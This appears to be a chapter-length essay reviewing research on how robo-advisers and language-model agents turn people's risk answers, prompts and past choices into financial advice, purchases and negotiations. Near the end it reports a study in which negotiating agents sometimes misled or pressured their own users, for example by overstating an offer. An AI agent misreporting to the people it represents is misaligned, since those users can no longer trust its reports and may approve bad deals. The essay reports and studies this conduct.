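Robo-advisers now commonly offer some access to a human adviser. By 2023, Ally Invest, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan had all introduced services that combined this access with automated advice, according to Morningstar (2023). This seems to be good for business, since Rossi and Utkus found that contact with a human adviser made people much more likely to sign up for Vanguard's service and less likely to leave.

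A conversation also gives the client a chance to correct the form. The woman who told her bank adviser to put "in between" because she had no idea could have explained that to a person willing to listen, whereas a scoring rule would have recorded a moderate attitude. Language models can hold that kind of conversation at a fraction of the cost of a human adviser. But a conversation can't be audited the way the German questionnaires were, because that audit relied on each questionnaire having a limited number of answers for a script to try.

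## How language models turn one answer into advice

More than half of adults in the US and the UK have used language models for personal financial guidance, according to industry surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (2026). Language models have no written scoring rule like the one a robo-adviser uses to turn a client's answers into a portfolio. If Anna gives a language model her age, income, savings and attitude to risk, it will reply with a percentage to hold in stocks and a paragraph of reasons, but those reasons may not describe what produced the percentage. To find out which details mattered, researchers have to change them and see whether the percentage changes.

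### Which details count

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients with different ages, incomes, savings, debts, time horizons and levels of risk tolerance. They made these details almost unrelated so they could separate the effect of age, for example, from that of wealth. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4) then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo trained simple statistical models to predict this advice from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

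Self-reported risk tolerance dominated. They put its share of the predictive weight at 57% to 88% across most models, though some of their detailed results for stocks are slightly lower: 88% in GPT-4o, 69% in GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% in the full GPT-5.4 and 54% in GPT-5.4 Mini. They summarise each pattern with a concentration index:

concentration = sum of the squared shares of predictive weight

The index would be 0.10 (10 × 0.1²) if ten details each carried a tenth of the weight, and 1 if one detail carried all of it. For GPT-4o's advice on stocks, it was 0.78, nearly all of which comes from risk tolerance (0.88² = 0.77). For GPT-5.4, risk tolerance contributes only about 0.31 to the index. Ross and Lo use "heuristic collapse" to describe advice that seems to reflect every detail but depends on one or two.

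It is debatable whether this is a fault. In the Merton-Samuelson rule, risk aversion is the only fact about the client that affects the stock share, so theory gives some support to a model that concentrates on it. According to Ross and Lo, Christian Fieberg and colleagues tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles, found the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate. A high index can also be harmless. In GPT-4o, whether the client had an education goal carried 84% of the weight for tax-advantaged accounts, which is sensible when one of the products is a college savings plan.

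The better objection is that the models neglected facts that should have mattered. Advisers have to consider how much risk a client can bear as well as how much the client is willing to take, and a model that looks mainly at willingness would largely overlook Ben's two-year deadline. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* reports a similar problem across 21 countries. Leading models gave nearly the same advice in every country, although their explanations referred to local conditions. The models also did not account for a household's balance sheet, even when the prompt stated it.

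As in the German audit of robo-advisers, the exact shares probably overstate how much risk tolerance would matter among real clients, because Ross and Lo made its four levels equally common.

Ross and Lo also required the models to search the web for interest rates and market conditions before giving advice, which the models never did when searching was optional. The required searches reduced the weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's advice from 82% to 42% for cash, but only from 88% to 81% for stocks. In GPT-5.4 Mini's advice, the weight for stocks rose. Portfolios became more diversified, but those from the three GPT-5.4 models also became more similar across clients, as might be expected when a search for interest rates returns the same facts for everyone.

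### One person, two answers

If advice depends mainly on one answer, errors in that answer will end up in the portfolio. To measure how much this matters, Bakshi and colleagues took 800 households that the Survey of Consumer Finances interviewed in both 2007 and 2009, and described each one twice to seven models. The two descriptions gave the same age, education, income and wealth, and differed only in whether they included the person's 2007 or 2009 answer about risk. Each model replied with the percentage of the household's financial assets that should be in stocks.

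| Model | Average change in stock share, all households | Households whose answer changed | Same description twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 points | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

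The last column shows how much the advice varied by chance when nothing in the description changed. This variation is small, so nearly all of the movement came from the client's answer. The recommended stock share moved by 20 points or more for between 23% and 35% of households, depending on the model.

The wording of the request had little effect on the result. Bakshi and colleagues tried telling the models to act in the client's best interest, letting the client speak in the first person, and asking for a split between stocks, bonds and cash, but no rewording changed a model's average by more than 2.5 points. The 2008 crisis doesn't explain the result either, because answers from the calmer Basel-Berlin retest produced changes of 11 to 18 points.

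The researchers also described each of 100 households eleven times, once with each rating from 0 to 10. The average recommended stock share was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at 10 than at 0. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any client, whatever their age or wealth. Based on what real households hold, the same change in rating would raise the stock share only from about 26% to 37%. But real portfolios are a poor standard, since people leave them unchanged for years.

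Bakshi and colleagues measured recommendations rather than losses, but the Merton-Samuelson cost formula gives a rough estimate of the losses. If 60% in stocks is right for Anna and a stray answer moves her 30 percentage points away from it, that costs her the equivalent of about $750 a year on her $200,000, a quarter of what she would lose to the extra fees in the Canadian study.

### Whether human advisers are steadier

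Human advisers respond to more of a client's details, but their advice also reflects their own preferences. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, asked each of 424 professional advisers and 450 lay people in Germany to recommend a share of risky investments for five invented clients. Both groups recommended more risk for clients with higher incomes and less for older or more cautious ones. Among the professionals, 75% ticked age as a relevant detail, 71% income and 69% risk tolerance. Participants who took more risk with their own money also recommended more risk to clients.

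In a 2026 follow-up, the same researchers compared human advice with a language model's. Bakshi and colleagues report that the model responded to declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as professionals or lay people did. *AI Financial Advice* describes the language models' advice in such a comparison as substantially random too. This does not fit well with the small chance variation in the table above, but the studies used different models and tasks, and either could explain the difference.

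Responding less to Anna's answer isn't necessarily better, because an adviser who half-ignores it passes on less of what she wants as well as less of her error. In the Canadian records, the adviser's identity explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than everything on the clients' forms. Anna's portfolio may therefore depend on which human adviser she happens to see, or on which box she ticks that day if she uses a language model instead.

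### How much the advice should move

If Anna's attitude matters, her portfolio should change when she gives a different answer. Given the survey's reliability of 0.47, Kelley's formula, described earlier, implies that only about a third of the difference between a surprising answer and the expected one is likely to reflect attitude. So if a model would move a client's portfolio by 27 points per level when her attitude is known for certain, it should move it by only about 9 points per level based on one answer.

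A model's ordinary advice may not show what it would do if it were certain, because the advice may already allow for error. If it does, reducing it again would count the error twice. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 200 households, adding a line that told the models that answers to this question are very reliable. A model that normally allows for error should then respond more strongly.

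Five of the seven barely did. Their ordinary response was 96% to 100% as strong as their response with the assurance. The figure was 89% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, against the 33% that Kelley's formula recommends. Dividing the first kind of figure by the second gives the approximate excess:

excess = ordinary response as a share of full response / 0.33

For Claude Sonnet 5.5 that ratio is 0.77 / 0.33, or 2.3, and for the five unresponsive models it is about 3. In Bakshi and colleagues' more exact calculation, the advice changes 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the answer's reliability justifies. This calculation depends on five assumptions. Three come with Kelley's formula: errors are unrelated to attitudes, errors are unrelated to facts about the client, and the retest correlation measures reliability. The other two are that the model's advice changes linearly with the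 answer and the facts, and that its response when told the answer is very reliable is its full response to attitude.

The last assumption can fail in either direction. The excess is overstated if a model kept allowing for error despite the assurance, and understated if it treated the assurance as an instruction to rely on the answer more than it otherwise would.

The excess also shrinks if the answer is more reliable than 0.47, as it would be if some people really changed their minds between the interviews. With the 0.57 from the six-month retest, the excess falls to a factor of 1.8 to 2.4, and with 0.68 it falls to 1.4 to 1.8. At 0.80, which is higher than Bakshi and colleagues have seen for any single question, Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows no clear excess and the others still respond 1.3 to 1.5 times too strongly. A factor of about two seems the most reasonable estimate. It is measured only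 against each model's own way of relating attitude to stocks, which might be wrong.

### Who gets the least stable advice

The recommended stock share changed most for young people, by an average of 20 percentage points for households under 40, compared with 10 for those aged 60 or over. Younger people changed their answers more often (53% versus 34%), and the models also reacted more when they did. At the boldest rating, the models recommended about 85% in stocks to clients under 40 but only 55% to those over 60, which protects older clients from some of their own errors.

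Poorer households also got less stable advice, with an average change of 17 points in the bottom third by wealth and 11 in the top third. Most of this gap seems to be due to age, since the median age was 40 in the bottom third and 55 in the top. Once the researchers held age, income and education fixed, they could no longer distinguish the effect of wealth from zero. The audit left out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets, so its results don't cover the poorest.

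A firm that tests its AI adviser on invented clients would miss this. Such tests usually check that a bold client gets more stocks than a cautious one, and a model that overreacts will pass easily. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that firms run returning clients' old and new answers through the system, keep everything else unchanged, and report how much the advice changes. Their audit cost about $98 in fees. They would like suitability assessments to include the result, though they don't claim that current rules require it.

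*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared the portfolios that professionals and language models recommended for the same hypothetical investors. King's College London's summary of the study, *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, recommends testing each model separately and on individual clients, because average results can look reasonable even when some people get poor advice.

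### Warning the model or asking more questions

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. Bakshi and colleagues told the models that about four in ten people choose a different statement when they answer again two years later. This warning made six models steadier, reducing their average change by 4 to 9 points, but had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol.

However, the warning also changed the advice. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the average recommended share in stocks across the models rose from 4% to 22%. It fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for clients at the two highest levels of risk tolerance. Kelley's formula would have moved the advice for each client towards what their age, income and wealth predict. The models gave more weight to age, but mostly they moved everyone towards the same moderate portfolio.

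Whether the warning helps depends on how many cautious answers are mistakes. Suppose two clients say they will take no risk. One means it and should hold 4% in stocks, while the other picked the wrong statement and should hold 60%. Under the Merton-Samuelson cost formula, moving both to 22% costs the first client the equivalent of 2% of her portfolio a year and saves the second about 0.7%. In this example, the warning does more good than harm only if at least roughly three-quarters of such answers are mistakes. This calculation leaves aside whether a model should overrule a client who meant what she said.

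Asking people more questions avoids overruling them, but it may not reduce error. For 171 people from the Basel-Berlin study, Bakshi and colleagues added answers to three questions about money, such as how likely the person would be to invest 10% of their income in a growth fund. The change in advice fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points in six models, but the differences between clients shrank by about as much, and everyone got a more cautious portfolio. A model that recommended 40% in stocks to everybody would be perfectly steady but useless, so the researchers divided the change in each person's advice by the spread of advice across people. On that measure, six of the seven models showed no detectable improvement.

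This doesn't refute the earlier calculation that averaging three parallel questions makes answers much more reliable. The three questions in the audit were about particular products, and a person may dislike government bonds for reasons unrelated to risk. Nobody has yet repeated the audit with a well-tested questionnaire.

### Asking which answer stands

A warning applies to every client, so it can't separate those who made a mistake from those who changed their minds. A human adviser who noticed a new answer could simply ask. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 200 of the survey households, treating the 2007 answer as the client's previous one and writing three scripts for what happened next:

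- **No change.** Today's answer is the same as before, and the client confirms it.
- **Mistake.** Today's answer is one level away, but when asked, the client says that they picked the wrong statement and the old answer still holds.
- **Change of mind.** Today's answer is one level away, and the client says that the change is deliberate.

A good adviser would give the client who made a mistake the same portfolio as the client who changed nothing, and would give the one who changed their mind a different portfolio. These are the averages across the seven models, in percentage points of stock share:

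| What the model had to go on | Unwanted change after a mistake | Response to a real change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Today's answer and the previous one | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| The same, with a warning about error | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| A clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| The question and reply, within a single prompt | 2.0 | 36.2 |

The warning halved the figures in both columns because it made the models less responsive to everyone. The question removed nearly all of the unwanted change and slightly increased the response to the real one. A single prompt containing the question and reply worked about as well as a conversation, so the benefit came from the information.

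The researchers fixed the prompts and success criteria before collecting answers. All seven models met the criteria for steadiness and responsiveness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed a third criterion because, after the exchange, it recommended 2.8 points less in stocks to clients who had changed nothing.

These results are a best case because the researchers wrote both sides of the exchange, so the models did not have to notice the discrepancy or think of a question about it. The scripted question asked whether the new answer reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. The scripted clients never chose uncertainty, though real clients often would, like the British bank customer who told her adviser to put "in between".

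Real clients may also give a clear answer but be wrong about what they want. Someone who sees their old answer next to the new one might confirm the old one to seem consistent. The advice would then be steadier without being closer to what they want. A new client has no previous answer to compare.

### What happened with people in the conversation

An earlier experiment used people instead of scripts. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at a university and analysed the results for 60. Each participant played two investors in turn, based on a short story about the investor's life and tastes. The stories implied three preferences, such as regular dividends or well-established companies. The adviser was Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, far weaker than those in the later audit. It asked questions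 until it determined that it had enough information, which typically took about five minutes.

The table shows the share of preferences the model identified, compared with a human financial expert who had the same instructions. Guessing would have got about half right.

| Investor | Human expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, likes healthcare companies | 78% | 78% |
| Cautious, wants a steady income | 89% | 82% |
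| Bold, looks for undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |

The expert interviewed only three people per investor, so each of those figures rests on nine preferences, but the model's result for the bold investor is still clearly poor. Some errors began with the participants, who confused growth stocks with value stocks (shares that look cheap for what the company earns or owns). Others came from the model, which sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had expressed, especially when the participant was unsure or gave conflicting answers. One participant was interested in companies that sell non-essential goods but wanted to avoid companies whose sales depend on the economy. These wishes conflict because sales of non-essential goods depend on the economy, and a good adviser would have asked which wish mattered more.

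Participants then discussed four companies with the model and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. Takayanagi and colleagues compared these rankings with an expert's ranking for the same investor. The average correlation was 0.11 when the model had no information about the investor and 0.31 when it had its notes from the interview. With notes that captured more than half of the investor's preferences, the correlation was 0.48. With notes that didn't, it was −0.23, meaning that participants' rankings tended to run opposite to the expert's.

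Bad notes may not fully explain that last result, because a participant who misunderstood the story could have caused both a poor interview and a poor ranking. But participants had little chance of catching the model's errors, because they couldn't tell whether it was using their preferences. They rated how well the adviser understood their needs at 5.7 out of 7 for the personalised version and 5.8 for the other.

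In the other half of the experiment, 31 people compared two versions of the model, one told to be extroverted and agreeable and the other conscientious and reserved. People ranked the companies somewhat better with the conscientious version (a correlation of 0.26, against 0.12), though this difference is small for 31 people ranking four companies each. Yet they were more willing to use the extroverted version again (5.5 out of 7, against 4.9). Those whose interviews had gone well with both versions also felt more comfortable relying on the extroverted one.

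A firm choosing between the two versions by customer ratings would have picked the extroverted one, and the transcripts suggest why. It used more positive words, dwelt on each company's strengths and passed over serious drawbacks. The conscientious version used more negative and uncertain words and gave a more balanced account, which some participants described as analytical but less confident. They may have mistaken its warnings about the companies for doubts about its own advice.

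## Instructing an agent in words or by example

If an adviser recommends that Anna put 95% of her savings into stocks, she can refuse. But when an agent invests, buys or bargains for her, she finds out only afterwards. Robo-advisers already trade without asking, but only to maintain a portfolio the client has accepted. A personal agent may have only a few sentences from Anna or a record of her past choices to guide it.

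Many people don't want to give up the final decision. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking each to judge one task from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel than health or professional work. In their written comments, they often wanted the AI to do much of the task but leave the final decision to them. These were opinions about imagined agents. In practice, people may tire of approving every small purchase, and the less they check, the more the outcome depends on what they told the agent at the start.

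### Thirteen choices or one prompt

Ellis and Huang, who devised the layover example, ran an experiment to test whether an agent learns more from a person's words or from their choices. They recruited American adults online in early 2026 and analysed the results for 267 of them, after excluding people whose instructions were useless or included pasted text.

Each participant made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. They then wrote a prompt, in ordinary language, for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Their bonus could depend on an agent's choice, so they had a reason to write carefully. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Nobody told them that the researchers would use these new choices to grade the agents.

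Some pairs were easy because one lottery was clearly better. Others tested for inconsistencies like the one in Allais's puzzle. For example, a participant might choose between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one. Another pair divided both chances by four, leaving a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger one. Many people choose the certain prize in the first pair and the chance of the larger prize in the second, a combination that expected utility theory rules out. A prompt such as "take the sure thing" would help an agent with the first pair but not the second.

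The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and their score was the share of the new choices they predicted correctly.

| What the agent had | New choices matched | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% | 8.5 |
| Two of their easy choices | 68% | 8.8 |
| The prompt they wrote | 71% | 9.2 |
| A prompt Claude wrote from their 13 choices | 73% | 9.5 |
| All 13 choices | 74% | 9.6 |

The choices worked better than the prompt by about 0.4 of a choice out of 13, a small difference but one unlikely to be chance (95% interval roughly 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points). Most of the matches came from the model's defaults, since it got 8.5 right with no information about the person. Giving it all 13 choices added about one more.

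Two choices worked as well as the prompt, as long as they were between pairs of lotteries without an obvious answer. When one lottery is clearly better, nearly everyone picks it, so an agent learns little about a person from that choice.

A score of 74% may be closer to the maximum than it looks. Suppose a participant always gets the two easy pairs right but, in the other 11, picks the option they usually prefer only 80% of the time. An agent that knew their preferences perfectly would match 10.8 of their 13 choices on average (2 + 11 × 0.8), or 83%. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices scored about the same as the agent, 75%, so the agent probably learned most of what could be learned from those choices.

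The test also favours the agent that learned from choices, because it uses the person's own choices as the correct answers. If someone misreads complicated lotteries in the same way every time, that agent copies the misreading and scores well, even if the person's prompt describes exactly what they want.

### What people left out of their prompts

Ellis and Huang think the prompts did worse because people struggle to put their preferences into words. The participants' prompts averaged 239 characters, while those Claude wrote from the same choices averaged 1,546. Participants used words like "highest" and "chance" much more often, while Claude used "expected" and "value" much more often. The agent did about as well with Claude's prompts as with the choices.

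So words can convey the information. But Claude wrote its prompts from the choices, so they restated the same evidence and don't show that people could have written anything as useful. The writer's skill also mattered. When the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote were no better than people's (71%), but when it read Claude's prompts, it matched 74%.

The gap varied widely from person to person. The choices worked better for 46% of participants, the prompt worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Among people who showed no Allais-type inconsistencies, the estimated gap was only about 1 percentage point. Each inconsistency, up to four, lowered the prompt's score by 4.1 points and the choices' score by 2.6, so the gap was about 7 points for people who showed all four. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which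 are harder to describe. Some may simply have chosen more randomly, which would make them harder to predict from any information but doesn't obviously explain why the prompt's score fell more.

Participants also chose which agent they would rather use. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that matched them better, which is not clearly different from chance (95% interval roughly 49% to 63%). Most (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they weren't choosing carelessly, but their expectations were often wrong. The task was hard because the two agents often differed by only a choice or two, which also meant that a wrong pick usually made little difference. Still, asking users whether they would rather instruct an agent in words or by example does not seem a good way to find out which works better.

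Models differ in how they settle conflicts between a person's instructions and example choices. When the prompt and the choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight but always pays for short connections might therefore get different tickets from the two models, without knowing there was a conflict.

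### When everyone has the same goal

In the lottery experiment, a bad prompt could mean that someone didn't know what they wanted or that they couldn't explain it. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra removed the first possibility by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota, once as the buyer and once as the seller. If the talks failed, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between split $4,000 between them. At $21,000, for example, the seller gained $3,000 and the buyer $1,000. Participants earned more when their agents got better deals, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them.

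Who wrote the instructions accounted for 73% of the variation in results, according to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk that Imas gave under the same title. If instructions were a neutral way of passing on a goal, the results should have differed only through the model's randomness. The writers' measured characteristics, such as demographics, personality and negotiating experience, accounted for about 17%, and the content of the prompts for 63%. These figures overlap, so they don't add up to 73%.

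*Agentic Interactions* (2026), the published summary, calls the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency" and reports that results varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people did so in person. In eLLMo's more detailed *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, about 35% of deals between people split the $4,000 evenly, compared with 14% of deals between agents. Women did worse than men when selling in person, but their agents did better than men's, although the agents had no information about gender. eLLMo sells simulated customers built from written descriptions, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that prompts matter.

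The experiment shows that a person can know their goal exactly and still lose a lot of money when they write instructions for an agent. These participants already knew they wanted the best price, so better elicitation would not have helped them. They needed a better idea of how to get it, and people's ideas about that can be wrong. Many entrants in a February 2025 online competition assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to MIT Sloan, but cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which analysed the competition, found that agents that were positive, expressed gratitude and asked questions reached more deals and got more value from them.

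### A market run by agents

In Imas and colleagues' study, participants could practise and only price mattered. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was closer to everyday use. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees to trade their own belongings and gave each a budget of $100. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then traded with each other for a week without consulting anyone.

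They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers trying out their own employer's product among colleagues, so other people might be less satisfied.

The interviews were good at finding out people's tastes but missed some obvious facts. One agent learned what its owner liked, then bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. Giving the agent a record of his purchases might have made this mistake more likely, since it would show he was willing to pay for exactly that snowboard. A person shopping for himself would never think to say "don't buy things I already own", just as the traveller didn't think to mention layovers.

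Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, while others asked them to be friendly. These instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining did get about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained most of the difference.

Anthropic notes that this result seems to conflict with Imas and colleagues' findings. The sample may have been too small to detect an effect. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, but the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. The median item price was $12, so the true effect could be large in either direction. The instructions also differed. A sentence about tone in a short interview gives an agent less guidance than a strategy that its author has tested and revised.

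The price may also be the wrong measure of success. One employee asked for friendly bargaining because he wanted his colleagues to think he was nice, not "a haggler". If his agent was polite and got an ordinary price, it did what he asked. Checking only the result can miss differences in how an agent bargains. In an experiment with older models, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 2026) found that people and language models made similar total gains from trade, but people proposed fairer trades while the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted.

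Other evidence suggests that instructions matter a great deal when they change a number that the bargaining depends on. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models acting for a buyer and a seller. The prompts stated how costly delay was to each side. These statements accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment was designed to produce in how the two sides split the gains. A firm may earn more by telling its agent to be more patient than the firm really is, so the most profitable instruction in a negotiation isn't always an accurate description of what the principal wants.

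### Losses that people did not notice

Project Deal also included a secret comparison of two models. The researchers ran the market four times at once, and only one run counted. In two of the others, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across the four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

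Participants later ranked the results of all four runs without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference. Participants also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. With only 28 people, some may have noticed a difference, but they seem to have missed most of the disadvantage of being represented by Haiku.

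This is understandable, because someone who gets $38 for a broken bike can't know that another agent would have got $65. It also fits the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, in which people rated an adviser about equally well whether or not it knew their preferences. However, using a better model doesn't always get a better result. Liang and Xu found that a capable model from Alibaba was the weakest seller when top models from different companies bargained with each other.

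### Trust in an agent that people helped to make

If people are poor at describing what they want and at judging the result, they might do better by building the agent step by step. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK. The agents dealt with questions about household energy, such as whether a supplier should be able to limit a home's power use at certain times in return for a discount.

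Each participant first filled in a survey about their values, personality and home. A language model turned the answers into a description of the participant, who corrected it in an interview. Participants then answered three questions about energy, compared their answers with the agent's, and improved the description when the answers differed. Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

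Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, though they had not seen its answers to the new scenarios. The agents' answers matched their owners' only some of the time. Some agents agreed with their owner on the direction of nearly every answer, while at least one disagreed on nearly all of them.

The mistakes followed a pattern. People sometimes chose "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, but the agents never did. The agents' answers also varied less than the people's. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce, the agent supported it and the person opposed it. The interviews hadn't covered electric cars, so the agents relied on general values and the benefits to the grid, while the people worried about needing the car in a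 hurry.

A user who sees only their own agent can't detect such a pattern. The agents did best on questions where most people agreed, which is where knowing the individual mattered least.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants could fix the agent whenever it failed a test, so they mostly finished with a success fresh in their minds. They had also put work into the description and could see their own details in it. Some changed their minds to agree with the agent. One participant thought a discount for poorer households should encourage them to use less power at busy times. After reading the agent's answer about how hard this would be for some families, the participant said it had captured "everything that I would want".

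A good argument may have persuaded that participant, in which case the agent helped. But the agent was supposed to find out what the participant thought, and instead it changed their mind. The same could happen if Claude wrote a prompt from someone's lottery choices and asked them to approve it. The prompt would probably be better than one they would have written themselves, and they might approve it whether or not it was right.

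The evidence for overtrust is suggestive at best. The study had only 12 participants and no comparison group who received an agent without helping to make it, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. Fell also warns against treating the second set of answers as the truth. One participant opposed cheaper tariffs for struggling households in the interview but was neutral when asked again later. The agent's answer didn't match the later one because it reproduced the view given in the interview.

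### From risk questionnaires to personal agents

Most of the evidence about what people say they want comes from investing, and it is tempting to apply it directly to agents. The argument would go like this:

1. People's answers about investment risk contain a lot of error, leave out important conditions and depend partly on how someone asks.
2. Their instructions to an AI agent have the same faults.
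3. The agent acts on those instructions more or less as given.
4. Nobody corrects the resulting mistakes before they do serious harm.

If all four premises hold, agents will often harm the people they are trying to serve. The retests and experiments described earlier strongly support the first premise. Whether the others hold depends on the task.

Noise probably carries over to written instructions about taste or attitude. A person who ticks "average risk" one year and "above average" two years later is unlikely to become consistent when asked to write a sentence instead. None of these experiments asked people to write their instructions twice. Researchers could easily do so, then give both versions to the same agent and see how much its actions change. Noise should matter much less for facts. A traveller who has to be in Washington by noon on Friday will give the same deadline every time.

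Unspoken conditions may be a bigger problem for agents than for advisers. An investment questionnaire reminds Ben to mention that he needs his money in two years, while an open instruction gives him no such prompt. But a language model can fill in much of what people leave out, because most people want similar things. It can infer that nobody wants to spend a night in an airport to save $20, but not that a particular customer already owns the snowboard.

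Poor self-knowledge also makes it hard for people to judge how well an agent serves them. People couldn't tell which agent matched their lottery choices better, and most didn't seem to notice when a weaker model got them worse prices. A developer therefore can't assume an agent works well just because its users are happy with it.

Premise 3 holds for some instructions but not others. Bakshi and colleagues found that language models gave one answer about risk about twice the weight its reliability justified. In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain hard had no detectable effect. An agent may follow a number, such as a price limit, closely but a request about tone only loosely, so an error in the number could do more damage.

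The comparison with investing is weakest at premise 4. The harm from a misunderstanding depends on how often it happens before someone corrects it:

total harm = cost of one mistake × number of times it happens

Suppose an agent buys Anna the wrong coffee every week, wasting $5 each time. If she notices after two weeks, she loses $10. But a single misunderstanding that puts Carla's pension in the wrong fund could lose her more than $200,000, and she might not find out for 40 years. The non-refundable flight falls between these extremes, because the traveller discovers the mistake quickly but can't undo it. The argument from investing is therefore strongest for large decisions that are hard to reverse and slow to show their results, and weakest for small, frequent purchases that people can return.

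Quick feedback helps only if it reveals the mistake, so on small tasks it protects people better against getting something they dislike than against overpaying. Anna can taste that the coffee is wrong, but she can't see that another agent would have paid less for it. If a weak agent overpays by $2.45 on each of 200 purchases a year, she loses $490 without any sign that something went wrong.

Conversation could prevent some mistakes. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that negotiated from a written description of their user's preferences with agents that could consult a user throughout. Another language model simulated the users. Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7% more on average, and a conversation at the start was enough to produce about half of that gain. The written descriptions already contained the user's preferences,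 so the gain can't have come from learning new ones. The simulated users may have made the agents bolder or given them useful advice.

Talking to the user also led to new kinds of misbehaviour. In 14.3% of the games, the agent misled its own user or put unjustified pressure on them, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real one was $48. A user who relies on a false report may approve something they would otherwise have refused, so how well conversation can correct an instruction depends on how accurately the agent describes the situation.

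Finally, a personal agent may see thousands of choices, while a financial adviser often has only a form. A long record averages out random error for the same reason that a longer questionnaire does, though in the lottery experiment each additional choice helped less than the one before. A long record also repeats any lasting distortion, such as an employer's travel policy or years of presents bought for someone else. It shows what a person did under conditions the agent may not know about, so an agent can't learn from even a very detailed record of someone's tastes that he bought the snowboard last winter and still has it, unless the record also covers what he owns.

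## When an agent should ask and when it should act

An agent that is unsure what the person it acts for wants can ask a clarifying question or act on its best guess. Suppose it is 80% sure which of two non-refundable tickets a traveller wants, and buying the wrong one costs the traveller $300. If the agent buys the likelier ticket without asking, the expected loss is 0.20 × $300, or $60. Asking first would avoid that loss if the traveller's answer were perfectly accurate.

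If the traveller's answer is right 90% of the time, the agent should follow it. It will then buy the wrong ticket 10% of the time and lose $30 on average, so the question saves $30. If the answer is right only 80% of the time, following it is no better than following the guess, and the question saves nothing. For a choice between two options with equally costly mistakes, the rule is:

value of asking = cost of a mistake × (accuracy of the answer − agent's confidence)

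Accuracy is the chance that the answer is right. If accuracy is lower than the agent's confidence, the question is worth zero, because the agent would do better to ignore the answer.

How much harm a mistake does depends on whether the agent can undo it. The last column shows the value of asking the same question if the traveller can exchange the wrong ticket for a $40 fee.

| Accuracy of the answer | Saved if a mistake costs $300 | Saved if a mistake costs $40 |
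|---|---|---|
| 100% | $60 | $8 |
| 90% | $30 | $4 |
| 80% | $0 | $0 |
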